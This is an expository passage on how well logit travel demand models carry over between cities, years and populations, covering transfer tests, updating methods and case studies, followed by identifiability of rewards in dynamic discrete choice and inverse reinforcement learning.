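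Ridership is the number of trips multiplied by the share that use the new service, so a ridership forecast can be correct even when both estimates are wrong. If a forecaster overestimates trips by half and underestimates the share by a third, the errors cancel. Errors can also compound, as they did in the official forecast for the Peachliner, a Japanese transit line. The forecast was 31,000 passengers a day in 1991, about 15 times the actual number. *Post-Project Evaluation of the Demand Forecast for a New Transit System* (Morikawa, Nagamatsu and Sanko, 2004) attributes a factor of 1.7 to the number of trips and a factor of 7 to the split between ways of travelling.

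*Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) urges modellers to compare forecasts with outcomes, as McFadden did, and to check whether individual travellers switch as the model predicts. The second check can reveal when a model correctly predicts a railway's share but is wrong about whether its passengers used to drive or take the bus.

Smart card records now make it much easier to check forecasts in detail. *Improving Transport Demand Forecasting* compares forecasts made in 2015 for the Hoekse Lijn, a railway in Rotterdam converted to a metro line, with card records from 2020 to 2025. Even after a 12% correction for the pandemic, use of eight of the ten stations was 9% to 40% below forecast. A larger uniform correction would narrow these gaps but could not explain why they vary so much between stations.

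*Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* had better results in Amsterdam. It fitted a model to passengers' journeys before a new metro line opened, then predicted their choices afterwards. Most of the coefficients changed between the two periods, but the old model predicted about as well as one fitted to the later data. The old model closely forecast individual choices and the share of passengers using each kind of transport, but was less accurate for particular routes and sections of the network. The task was easier than Train's because Amsterdam already had a metro and the forecasters could observe people using it.

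## Moving a model to another place, date or population

As the Amsterdam metro forecasts showed, a model can still predict accurately after its coefficients have changed. A forecaster who applies a model to another town, a later year or a different group of people therefore needs to know more than whether the coefficients have changed, because some changes hardly affect the forecast and others are easy to correct with a little local data.

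### Different tastes or a different scale

Suppose a logit model has coefficients of −0.02 per minute and −0.10 per dollar when fitted in one town, and −0.03 and −0.15 when fitted in a second. Both coefficients are 1.5 times as large in the second town. People in both towns would pay 20 cents to save a minute, so they may have the same tastes and differ only in scale, with choices in the second town being less random. But if the second town's cost coefficient were −0.10, as in the first, no single multiplier would turn one set of coefficients into the other. People in the second town would then pay 30 cents to save a minute, so their tastes would differ from those in the first.

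Estimates also differ by chance, so researchers need a test. They usually use one that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published in 1993. Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a textbook chapter on market surveys, lists typical uses, such as comparing men with women, one country with another, or one wave of a survey with the last. The researcher fits the model to each data set separately, then fits two pooled models to the combined data. Here are the results for an invented example with six coefficients.

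| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients for each town | −1,000 − 500 = −1,500 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Same coefficients, free scale | −1,504 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Same coefficients, same scale | −1,520 | 6 |

The first step tests whether tastes are the same. Separate coefficients raise the log-likelihood by 4 compared with the pooled model that has a free scale. If tastes are the same, twice this gain follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters. The statistic is 8, which is below the 5% cut-off of 11.1 for 12 − 7 = 5 degrees of freedom, so the researcher doesn't reject equal tastes.

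The second step tests whether the towns also have the same scale. Letting the scale differ between towns raises the log-likelihood by 16, which gives a test statistic of 32 with 7 − 6 = 1 degree of freedom. The cut-off is 3.8, so she rejects equal scales. The towns appear to share tastes, but people in one choose more consistently.

The first step has five degrees of freedom, not six, because one of the six is used to estimate the free scale. With only one shared coefficient, it would have none, because a change in scale could account for any difference.

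If the first step rejects equal tastes, the second has no clear meaning, because a single multiplier no longer describes how the towns differ. The researcher can then let one coefficient differ, such as cost, and check whether the rest still match. Testing every coefficient separately risks false positives. Sawtooth Software calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

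Option constants need separate treatment because they reflect things like the comfort of the local buses, and there is little reason to expect them to match. If two of the six coefficients are constants and the researcher lets them differ throughout, the pooled model with a free scale has nine parameters (four shared coefficients, four constants and the scale), and the first step has three degrees of freedom.

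The result also depends on the amount of data. If both data sets were five times as large and showed the same pattern, every log-likelihood would be five times as far from zero, and the first statistic would be 40 instead of 8. The researcher would then reject equal tastes, even though the difference between the towns was no larger. Passing the test with little data is therefore weak evidence that tastes match, and failing it with a lot of data may reflect a difference too small to matter.

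### Correcting a model with local data

The cheapest method is simple transfer, which applies the source model unchanged:

u_i = c_i + Σ_k β_k x_ik

Here c_i is the constant of option *i*, x_ik is the option's value on attribute *k*, and β_k is the coefficient on that attribute. The forecaster needs the attributes of the target options but doesn't need a record of what people there chose. Without that record, she cannot check the forecast.

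If she knows the market shares in the target, from a census for example, she can replace the constants and keep everything else:

u_i = c′_i + Σ_k β_k x_ik

The analyst finds the new constants by adding the logarithm of (actual share / predicted share) to each option's constant, recalculating the predictions, and repeating until the predicted shares match the actual ones. Rossi and Bhat (2014), in *Guide for Travel Model Transfer*, written for the US Federal Highway Administration, report that even this correction typically works better than simple transfer. But they warn that it also changes how strongly the model responds to the attributes, and may only compensate for other faults.

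Suppose a model with two options predicts that 10% of commuters will take the bus, but the actual share is 20%. To match it, we raise the bus constant by 0.81. If each minute lowers utility by 0.02, the original model predicts that making the bus ten minutes faster will raise its share by 1.9 percentage points. The corrected model predicts 3.4 points, although the time coefficient hasn't changed. The larger response is right if people in the target town simply like buses more. If the model missed the share because its time coefficient is wrong there, the new constant hides the error, and the forecast for the faster bus may be worse than before.

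Transfer scaling, which Atherton and Ben-Akiva proposed in 1976, also estimates the scale from target data:

u_i = c′_i + *s* × Σ_k β_k x_ik

Estimating the constants and the multiplier *s* requires a sample of individual choices, because market shares alone don't show how strongly people respond to differences in time or cost. The sample can be small because these are the only parameters estimated. Rescaling is the natural correction for the two towns in the example, where the test rejected equal scale but not equal tastes. It keeps the ratios of the coefficients fixed, as Xie, Hillel and Jin (2021) point out in *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation*. If people in the target would pay more to save a minute, no value of *s* can reproduce that.

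### Averaging two estimates of one coefficient

The other methods let the target data change each coefficient separately. In Bayesian updating, the forecaster fits the whole model to the small target sample, then averages the two estimates of each coefficient. The weights are the inverses of the squared standard errors, so the more precise estimate counts for more:

b = (b_S / se_S² + b_T / se_T²) / (1 / se_S² + 1 / se_T²)

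Suppose the source estimate is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.01, and the target estimate is −0.16 with a standard error of 0.04. The inverse-variance weights are 10,000 and 625, so the weighted average is −0.104, which is still close to the source estimate.

This formula treats the gap between −0.10 and −0.16 as sampling error around a single true value. If people in the two places really differ, the large source sample provides a precise estimate of the wrong number. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Denis Bolduc's combined estimator (1987) allows for such a difference by adding the squared gap to the variance of the source estimate:

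b = (b_S / (se_S² + (b_T − b_S)²) + b_T / se_T²) / (1 / (se_S² + (b_T − b_S)²) + 1 / se_T²)

The squared gap is 0.0036, which raises the source variance from 0.0001 to 0.0037 and cuts its weight from 10,000 to 270.

| Method | Share of weight on source | Share of weight on target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 94% | 6% | −0.104 |
| Combined estimator | 30% | 70% | −0.142 |

The data don't show which estimate is better. The gap of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.041, so it is only about one and a half standard errors from zero and could be chance. Bayesian updating treats the whole gap as chance, while the combined estimator treats it all as a real difference. A compromise is to subtract from the squared gap the 0.0017 that chance alone would contribute on average. This leaves 0.0019 for the squared real difference and gives an estimate of −0.133.

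Ben-Akiva, Bolduc and Pene (1995), in *The Combined Estimator Approach to Model Transferability and Updating*, explain that combining the source and target estimates helps mainly by lowering variance. Their estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the target estimate alone when the real difference between the places is relatively small, and they provide a test for whether it is. If the difference is large, the forecaster does better to ignore the source.

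With several coefficients, the same formulas use matrices of variances and covariances. Both methods require the two models to have identical attributes, measured the same way. They also don't separate differences in taste from differences in scale. If every target coefficient is about 1.6 times its source value, one multiplier describes the difference well, and averaging the coefficients one by one would obscure that pattern.

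In joint estimation, the researcher goes back to the original source choices and fits one model to both data sets, maximising

L_S(c, β) + L_T(c′, *s*β)

where L_S and L_T are the log-likelihoods of the source and target choices. This is the pooled model from the taste and scale test, except that the constants differ. She can choose which coefficients the places share, and test each choice. The table sets out what every method requires.

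| Method | From the source | From the target | Assumed the same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transfer | Coefficients and constants | No choices | Everything |
| New constants | Coefficients and constants | Market shares | Coefficients and scale |
| Transfer scaling | Coefficients | Small sample of choices | Ratios of coefficients |
| Bayesian updating | Coefficients, constants and their variances | Small sample, large enough to fit the model | Everything, apart from sampling error |
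| Combined estimator | As for Bayesian updating | As for Bayesian updating | Nothing exactly, but large differences reduce the benefit |
| Joint estimation | The original choices | Small sample of choices | The coefficients the researcher decides to share |

### Combining survey choices with real ones

Researchers can treat a survey of hypothetical choices and a record of real ones as two settings, even when both come from the same town. Estimating a model jointly from both sources can then combine the survey's wider range of options with the realism of actual choices.

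The researcher uses the same attribute coefficients across the data sets but lets the scale differ and gives each data set its own constants. For the forecast, she uses the scale and constants of the real choices. A new railway has no constant in the real-choice data, so she takes the difference between its constant and an existing option's constant in the survey, rescales it using the formula in the previous section, and carries it over to the forecast.

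The approach works only if tastes match in the two settings. In the railway example, a scale of 2 accounted for the difference between time coefficients of −0.04 in the survey and −0.02 in real choices. If the cost coefficients are −0.10 and −0.05, the same scale fits them too, and an hour is worth $24 in both settings. But if the real cost coefficient is also −0.10, an hour is worth $24 in the survey and only $12 in real choices, and no single scale fits both time and cost. This might happen if people spend imaginary money more freely than their own. The researcher could then share the time coefficients, let the cost coefficients differ, and use the real one for the forecast. This is still a judgement, because she is assuming that time, not cost, means the same in both settings.

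Testing whether coefficients from survey and real choices match requires at least two shared coefficients, since one can always be matched by adjusting the scale. The usual test is also too strict for survey data. If each respondent makes eight choices, they all reflect her tastes, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. A log-likelihood that treats them as independent can make a small difference between survey and real choices look more certain than it is.

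### Measuring how much of the model survives

A rejected hypothesis doesn't show how much worse the forecasts will be. In 1982 Frank Koppelman and Chester Wilmot proposed a measure that does, the transfer index. It is the share of the locally fitted model's gain in log-likelihood that the carried model keeps, where both gains are measured from a simple reference model:

transfer index = (L_carried − L_reference) / (L_local − L_reference)

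The second town's locally fitted model has a log-likelihood of −500 on that town's choices. Suppose that, on the same choices, a model with only option constants has −600 and the first town's model has −525. The first town's model then gains 75 of the possible 100 points over the constants-only model, so its index is 75%. If rescaling its coefficients raises its log-likelihood to −505, the index rises to 95%.

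A strict test would reject the unscaled model, even though it keeps three quarters of the available gain. The usual test statistic, twice the gap between the local and carried log-likelihoods, is 50, far above the cut-off of 12.6 for six coefficients.

The index depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is a model that gives every option an equal chance, with a log-likelihood of −900, the unscaled model's index rises from 75% to 94%, though its predictions are the same. Indices from two studies are comparable only if both use the same kind of reference. Even the true coefficients would typically score slightly below 100%, because the local model is fitted to the choices used for scoring. With six coefficients, this gives the local model an average advantage of about 3 units of log-likelihood, so the true coefficients would typically score about 97% in this example. The index is negative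 if the carried model does worse than the reference.

### Commuting in Toronto and Sydney

A forecaster moving a model to another city can first collect data on some choices made there. If she is predicting travel twenty years ahead, no such data exist yet, so she can only take pairs of past surveys and test how well a model fitted to the earlier survey would have predicted the later one.

Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice*, tested how well models of commuting in the Toronto area transfer between years, using surveys from 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006. They fitted each year's model to between 50,000 and 76,000 journeys from home to work. The models predicted where people worked and whether they drove, rode as a passenger, took local public transport or walked. Their reference model reproduced the share and average distance of each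 way of travelling, so it was harder to beat than a model that gives every option an equal chance.

| Attributes in the model | Index, 1986 to 1996 | Index, 1986 to 2006 | Index, 2006 to 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, distances and costs | 52% | 46% | 67% |
| Also cars in the household | 69% | 68% | 76% |
| Also age and sex | 73% | 78% | 76% |

Adding personal characteristics helped in every transfer that could be tested, and car ownership helped most. One explanation is that a model without car ownership includes its effect in the constants, which become wrong when more people buy cars.

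The length of the gap made little difference. Averaged across both directions, the index for the model with car ownership was 72% over five years, 71% over ten, 66% over fifteen and 72% over twenty. These figures give little support to the claim in Fox and colleagues' abstract that transferability generally declines with time.

They also compared the coefficients after correcting for scale. The scale was 12% lower in 1996 than in 1986, 15% lower in 2001 and 7% lower in 2006, so commuters' choices had become harder to explain. They suggest this may be because jobs had moved to the suburbs, or because incomes, which the model doesn't include, had become more unequal. The next table shows the average size of the change since 1986 in each group of coefficients, for the model with car ownership.

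| Coefficients | 1996 | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel times and distances | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| Cars in the household | 17% | 29% | 17% |
| Costs | 52% | 161% | 38% |
| Constants | 75% | 244% | 256% |

Coefficients on time and distance transferred best, followed by those on car ownership. Percentage changes make the constants seem to transfer worse than they did, because they depend on which option is the base. The constant for walking, relative to driving, was −0.17 in 1986 and 0.62 in 2006, a change of more than 400% only because the starting value was close to zero. The change is equivalent in utility to about 19 minutes of driving, which is still a large error in a forecast.

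The model had two cost terms, one for cost and one for its logarithm. Between 1986 and 2006, one became stronger and the other weaker, but their combined effect changed by less than a tenth for journeys costing between $1 and $3. In 2001, however, the effect of an extra cent on a $1 journey was more than a third smaller than in 1986, so cost sensitivity was not always stable. The 2001 survey treated some ways of travelling differently, which may have contributed.

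Some of the change in cost sensitivity is predictable, because a dollar matters less to people as they become richer. In 13 of 18 trial transfers, Fox and colleagues got the best fit by reducing costs in line with the growth of Ontario's output per person.

Public transport's share fell from 20.3% in 1986 to 14.7% in 1996, but the fullest 1986 model predicted 11.8%, overstating the fall by half. It also predicted less than half the increase in average journey length. Its forecast of journey length for 2006 was nearly right, but only because it predicted growth after 1996 that did not happen. The transfer index was higher for 2006 than for 1996, yet the typical error in the forecast shares was also higher, at 2.4 percentage points compared with 1.8. A forecaster who cares about market shares should check them directly rather than rely on the index.

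*Temporal transferability of mode-destination choice models* (Fox, 2015), a later study of Toronto and Sydney, again found that the coefficients on travel time and personal characteristics were more stable than the cost coefficients and the constants. Models of commuting were more stable than models of other journeys, which matters because most earlier evidence concerned commuters. Fox also tried mixed logit models that let sensitivity to cost and travel time vary. These fitted the original data better but were no more transferable, perhaps because they had overfitted those data.

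Time coefficients do not always transfer better than other coefficients. Fox and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies that used statistical tests and found that four supported transfer over time, but a study of Helsinki found that three of four coefficients on times and costs had changed within seven years. Most of those studies covered ten years or less, while planners often forecast for twenty or more.

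### When new data are better on their own

Updating a model assumes that the old data are still useful. In *Criteria for selecting model updating methods for better temporal transferability*, Sanko (2020) tested this with surveys of commuters in Nagoya, Japan, from 1971, 1981, 1991 and 2001. He fitted models to pairs of the earlier surveys and scored them on 10,000 choices between rail, bus and car from the 2001 survey. The table shows his results with 10,000 choices from 1971 and 10,000 from 1981.

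| Method | Log-likelihood on 2001 choices | Coefficient per hour of travel |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 model, unchanged | −6,522 | −0.61 |
| Bayesian updating | −5,776 | −1.09 |
| Transfer scaling | −5,672 | −0.77 |
| Joint estimation | −5,317 | −1.92 |
| Combined estimator | −5,226 | −1.81 |
| 1981 data only | −5,225 | −1.81 |
| Model fitted to 2001 | −4,716 | −2.60 |

Every update improved on the unchanged 1971 model, but none beat the model fitted without the 1971 data. This was because tastes had changed, not only scale. The travel time coefficient tripled between 1971 and 1981, while most others changed much less. Transfer scaling could only multiply every coefficient by the same 1.27. Bayesian updating treats the 1971 and 1981 estimates as measurements of the same number, so it gave a value between them. The combined estimator gave the old data almost no weight because the gap was too large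 to be due to chance. Joint estimation did fairly well because Sanko gave travel time a separate scale from personal characteristics.

A planner with 10,000 recent choices has little need for older ones, so the comparison is more useful for small recent samples. Sanko repeated the exercise with 12 sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, drawing 1,000 samples of each size. With at least about 300 to 500 recent choices, using recent data alone most often gave the best forecast, and this threshold barely depended on the number of older choices available. In one case, a model fitted to 500 recent choices predicted better than one fitted to the same choices plus 10,000 older ones.

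With fewer recent choices, joint estimation or transfer scaling often gave the best forecast, though never by a statistically significant margin. He recommends joint estimation when conditions have changed a lot between the surveys. When they have changed little, he recommends transfer scaling if the old sample is large and joint estimation if it is small. He doesn't recommend Bayesian updating or the combined estimator in any of the cases he studied.

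The Nagoya results contradict the ranking in the American guide. Rossi and Bhat expect Bayesian updating to give better transferability than transfer scaling because it uses more information from the source. In Nagoya, using more of that information was often a disadvantage. With Bayesian updating, a larger old sample made the forecasts worse because it gave more weight to coefficients that no longer applied.

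The threshold of 300 to 500 is not a general rule. Sanko's model had only eight coefficients, including two constants, and left out cost because Japanese employers usually pay for commuting. A model with more coefficients would need more data. A small sample may also contain nobody from a particular group, which makes that group's coefficient impossible to estimate. Only 1.6% of the commuters in 1981 were 65 or older, so a random sample of 100 has a 20% chance of including none of them. Sanko left failed estimates out of his averages, which makes the methods that failed most often look better than they are, but he based his recommendations on how often each method came first.

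Two earlier studies that Sanko reviews, of Helsinki and Toronto, also found little benefit from old data once there were at least 400 recent choices, except in a Toronto model without personal characteristics, where joint estimation did best with 400 or 800 recent choices. Both studies are weaker evidence than Sanko's because they drew each small sample only once and tested the models on data from the same year as the recent sample.

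### From one city to another

In the 1970s many researchers hoped that models of individual choices would work anywhere without adjustment, because they described behaviour instead of local traffic patterns. Koppelman and Rose (1985), in *Geographic Transfer of Travel Choice Models*, reviewed the research and concluded that this hope was unfounded. Success varied with the kind of model, its attributes and the places involved. Adjusting the models to local data made their performance better on average and less variable.

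Nearly thirty years later, Rossi and Bhat still found no basis for saying when coefficients will transfer from one area to another. Some studies suggested that transfer works better between areas that are similar in size and population, or in the same American state, but nobody had defined similarity precisely. Researchers compiling a national handbook of transferable coefficients looked for regional characteristics that improved transfer and found none. They grouped the coefficients by city size partly because users were familiar with that arrangement.

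Most of the studies that tried updating found that it improved the transferred model. This is consistent with the Nagoya results, since an updated model can perform better than an unchanged one but worse than a model fitted only to local data. The guide recommends fitting a local model if there are enough data and staff to do it well. It doesn't give a minimum sample size, because that depends on how rare the options are and how many groups of people the planner wants to distinguish.

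Rossi and Bhat advise planners who transfer a model to transfer all of it rather than a few coefficients, because each coefficient depends on what else the model includes. For example, if a source model includes the number of cars in the household and the target data don't, the source model's constant for the bus describes people without cars, and applying it to everyone would exaggerate bus use. Definitions also have to match. A coefficient for "high-income" households is of little use in a city that uses a different income cutoff, and even the same cutoff means something different where housing costs twice as much.

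Some parts of a travel model transfer less well than others. Rossi and Bhat consider models of how people travel suitable for transfer, but doubt that models of where people go are suitable. How far people will travel to a shop depends on how far away the shops are, so a coefficient fitted in a compact city will reflect the city's layout as well as its residents' tastes.

Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, compared four ways of transferring a model from Amsterdam to Manchester to predict the use of hubs where people can pick up shared electric vehicles. Combining rescaling with new constants worked best. Rescaling improved predictions of individual choices, while new constants improved predictions of the overall shares. This makes sense because new constants bring the predicted shares into line with the actual ones, and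 the scale determines how strongly each person's probabilities depend on her own options.

Kavta and colleagues' best model was a mixed logit, whereas Fox found that mixed logit had no advantage when models were transferred over time in Toronto and Sydney. The results don't necessarily conflict, since Kavta and colleagues could correct their model with data from Manchester. But one pair of cities can't show that mixed logit models generally transfer better between places.

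Mixed logit models are hard to fit to small target samples because they have many parameters. Xie and colleagues propose starting from the source model's estimates and updating them repeatedly with the target choices. They hold back some of those choices and stop updating when predictions for them no longer improve, so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the rest. In two case studies, the resulting models predicted better than those from two other Bayesian procedures, one that started from random values and one that started from the source estimates but didn't stop early. The method can also adapt a model of a whole population to a subgroup with few recorded choices.

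### Carrying environmental values between sites

A government agency that needs to value an environmental improvement, such as cleaner water in a lake, may use the value from a study of another lake instead of paying for a new survey. In a logit model, this value is the coefficient on water quality divided by the coefficient on cost, with the sign reversed. Scale cancels in this ratio, so the value can carry over even if people choose more randomly at one lake than at the other.

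A change in the cost coefficient alone changes the dollar value of an improvement. Suppose a cleaner lake adds 0.6 to utility at the first site and each dollar subtracts 0.02, so the improvement is worth $30 to a household. If the cleaner lake adds the same 0.6 at the second site but each dollar subtracts 0.03, the improvement is worth $20 there, and the value carried over from the first site is 50% too high. Researchers can calculate this error only when both sites have been studied. The second site's value is also an estimate, so part of any gap may be sampling error in the second study.

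The agency can apply the fitted formula at the second lake instead of the $30. For example, if the source model describes how sensitivity to cost falls with income, the agency can enter the incomes of people near the second lake. This corrects for the difference in income but not for anything the model leaves out. A clean lake is probably worth less to people who have three others nearby, and a model that includes only the lake's own attributes can't adjust for that.

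## When the same actions lead to different consequences

In the transfers described so far, choosing an option directly determined the outcome. Someone who picked the bus got a bus ride, with its own journey time and fare. But many choices are only steps towards something else. The left turn in the first section, for example, no longer got the driver home once the bridge had closed.

### A logit rule for long-run values

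Models of sequential choice describe a person's situation as a state, such as the junction she has reached. In each state she picks an action, which brings an immediate reward. Transition probabilities are the chances of moving to each possible next state, given the current state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81.

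The long-run value of action *a* in state *x* is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_y T(y | x, a) V(y)

Here γ is the discount factor, T(y | x, a) is the probability of moving to state *y*, and V(y) is the long-run value of being there. With a scale of 1, the logit formula gives the probability of each action:

P(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b))

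V(x) = ln Σ_b exp(Q(x, b))

The second line is the average value of the best action, including the random terms, whose mean is set to zero. Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts from a guess and recalculates both until they stop changing. Discounting ensures there is only one solution.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this model to 1987, when Rust extended McFadden's logit model to choices over time. Economists call it dynamic discrete choice. Machine-learning researchers reached it through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Economists explain the randomness in people's choices with the random terms of the ordinary logit model, while machine-learning researchers usually assume that the person herself randomises, as though she received a bonus for varying her actions. Kang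 (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that both versions are the same probabilistic model, so a forecaster can use results from either field.

Rust fits the model by trying candidate rewards and solving for the long-run values each time, which is slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) summarises. Differences in long-run value can be calculated directly from the choice probabilities, because ln(P(a | x) / P(b | x)) equals Q(x, a) − Q(x, b). Newer methods can handle very large problems. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

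### Two explanations for the same turns

Suppose drivers at a fork can go left to A or right to B, where the journey ends, and 73% go left. The odds of going left are 2.7 to 1, so the long-run value of going left must be 1 higher than that of going right. Drivers may like the left-hand road itself, perhaps because the turn is easier. Or they may like being in A, in which case arriving there must be worth 1 more than arriving in B, after discounting.

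Now suppose the council rebuilds the roads so that left leads to B and right leads to A. If drivers like the left-hand road, 73% will still go left, but if they like A, only 27% will. More data from the original fork can't show which explanation is right, because both give the same probabilities there.

Many other explanations fit too. If going left is worth 3 more in itself but being in A is worth 2 less, 73% of drivers go left at the original fork and 99% do after the swap. A forecaster can get any forecast for the swapped fork by dividing the difference of 1 in other ways.

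Carrying over the observed frequencies means assuming that drivers care only about the turn. The economist Robert Lucas warned against this kind of forecast in 1976, arguing that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take his critique as a reason to look for the specific reward people respond to, since a reward that only reproduces their behaviour may fail elsewhere. Rawat and Rust mention a model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers that correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-back routes, but those routes ran through the same city, so the result doesn't show whether the model would work elsewhere.

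### The rewards that fit equally well

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a given set of logit probabilities when the researcher knows the transitions and the discount factor. Take any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, and set

r(x, a) = ln P(a | x) + v(x) − γ Σ_y T(y | x, a) v(y)

To check that this reward fits, suppose v(x) is the long-run value of each state *x*. The reward's last term then cancels the value of what follows, so the long-run value of action *a* is ln P(a | x) + v(x). Its exponential is P(a | x) × exp(v(x)), so the logit formula gives the observed probabilities. Over all actions, these exponentials add up to exp(v(x)), whose logarithm is v(x), as we supposed.

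With 10 states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of *v*. Setting them all to zero makes each reward the logarithm of the choice probability. These rewards always fit perfectly, but they imply that people would make the same choices however the transitions changed.

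In economics, Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) had already established how much such models leave undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions. In that setting, the rewards in situations that never arise are also undetermined. Randomness in people's choices helps the researcher. If people always took the best action, the data would show only which action was best, and a constant reward would fit any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good.

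The same function of the state appears in reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide an artificial agent's training without changing which behaviour is best. Cao and colleagues relate their theorem to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who showed that the best behaviour stays the same if the extra reward for moving from *x* to *y* is γh(y) − h(x), for any function *h*. Over a long sequence, the bonus for arriving in each state cancels the deduction for leaving it, so only the deduction for the starting state remains, and this is the same for every course of action.

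This works whatever the transitions are, because the bonus depends on where the agent arrives. A reward fitted to choices may instead attach the average bonus, calculated with the source environment's transitions, to the action. At the fork, a bonus for reaching A then becomes a bonus for going left, which is equivalent only as long as left leads to A.

### Assumptions that make a reward transferable

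Economists often assume that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. The logit formula then gives one equation per state for the unknown long-run values:

V(x) = r(x, a₀) − ln P(a₀ | x) + γ Σ_y T(y | x, a₀) V(y)

where a₀ is the reference action. Solving these equations gives V, and the remaining rewards follow from it. The option to leave is often a natural reference. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading fiction in instalments, which sets the reward for stopping, and for everything afterwards, to zero. They warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit the source data perfectly, but its forecasts may fail.

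Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show when this determines the reward up to a constant in environments where each action has only one possible outcome. Chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if a person could reach either from the same previous state. With three or more actions, the assumption can also be tested. In the example with 10 states, 20 differences in log probability must follow from 10 values of *v*, and most patterns of behaviour would fail that test. Rawat and Rust consider the assumption rarely realistic in economics, where actions usually have costs of their own.

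The two approaches contradict each other at the fork. Drivers have no more choices once they reach A or B, so a researcher using reference actions has to assume what the rewards are there. If she sets both to zero, as is common, she will conclude that drivers like going left. A researcher who assumes that rewards depend only on the state will conclude that they like A. Both models fit the original fork perfectly, but after the swap they predict that 73% and 27% of drivers, respectively, will go left.

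A formula with few coefficients can also be enough to determine the rewards, for example by making every reward proportional to minutes of driving. The forecast then depends on the formula holding in the new setting too.

Observing people with the same rewards in more than one environment is safer. If half the drivers go left after the swap, the values of going left and of being in A must be equal. They must also add up to 1, so each is 0.5. Differences in patience can help too. If A is the attraction and drivers have a discount factor of 0.9, arriving in A must be worth 1.11 more than arriving in B. At the fork, a second group with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.45 would value that advantage at only 0.5, and 62% of them would go left. If the attraction is the left-hand road, 73% of each group would go left.

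Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ sufficiently. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. But the people observed must share the same rewards. Drivers in two towns may have different tastes as well as different roads, and an analyst using this method would mistake a difference in taste for information about the shared reward. Observing the same drivers before and after a change reduces this risk.

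Field experiments provide the most direct evidence that fitted rewards can carry over. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and a study by Lee and colleagues. In both, a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. These results are encouraging, but two studies are too few to tell how often such forecasts fail.

### Forecasts that do not require the full reward

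*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that the data can determine some forecasts even when they don't determine which reward is right, and offers a general framework for finding out which forecasts those are. The table shows the share of drivers going left after various changes to the fork.

| Change | Going left is worth 1 more | Being in A is worth 1 more |
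|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A charge lowers the reward for going left by 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| The reward for going left doubles | 88% | 73% |
| The destinations swap | 73% | 27% |

The charge has the same effect under both explanations because it subtracts a known amount from every candidate reward. The transitions haven't changed, so rewards that were equivalent before the charge remain equivalent after it. The effect of doubling a reward, however, depends on how large the reward was originally.

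Forecasts for removing an action still hold for the same reason as those for the charge. Suppose the left-hand road leads to a bridge, where drivers can cross or take a slower road along the river. If the model treats the bridgehead as a separate state, closing the bridge removes one action there and changes no other transition. All the rewards that fit the data then give the same forecast of how many drivers will still go left at the fork.

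That forecast depends heavily on what share of drivers took the river road while the bridge was open. If 1 in 100 did, the closure lowers the value of reaching the bridgehead by ln 100, or 4.6. Ignoring discounting over that single step, the share going left falls from 73% to 2.6%. If 1 in 1,000 did, that share falls to 0.3%. So the forecaster needs accurate data on a rare choice, and the logit formula has to hold for that choice.

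Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, caution that choice data determine only a narrow set of forecasts exactly, and study how much researchers can learn about the others. In the fork example, if a forecaster assumes that drivers don't dislike the left-hand road and don't prefer B to A, the share going left after the swap must be between 27% and 73%. That range may be too wide for planning, but it shows how much of a more precise forecast would come from assumptions instead of data.

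### How different the source environments must be

The results on several environments assume that the researcher knows the choice probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that small errors in these probabilities can ruin a transfer even when two environments meet the rank condition. In their example, an agent wants to be in one of two states. In the first environment its actions don't affect where it goes, and in the second they hardly do, so it acts almost at random in both. A reward with the opposite sign, as though the agent wanted to avoid that state, fits almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions matter, the reversed reward leads to very poor results.

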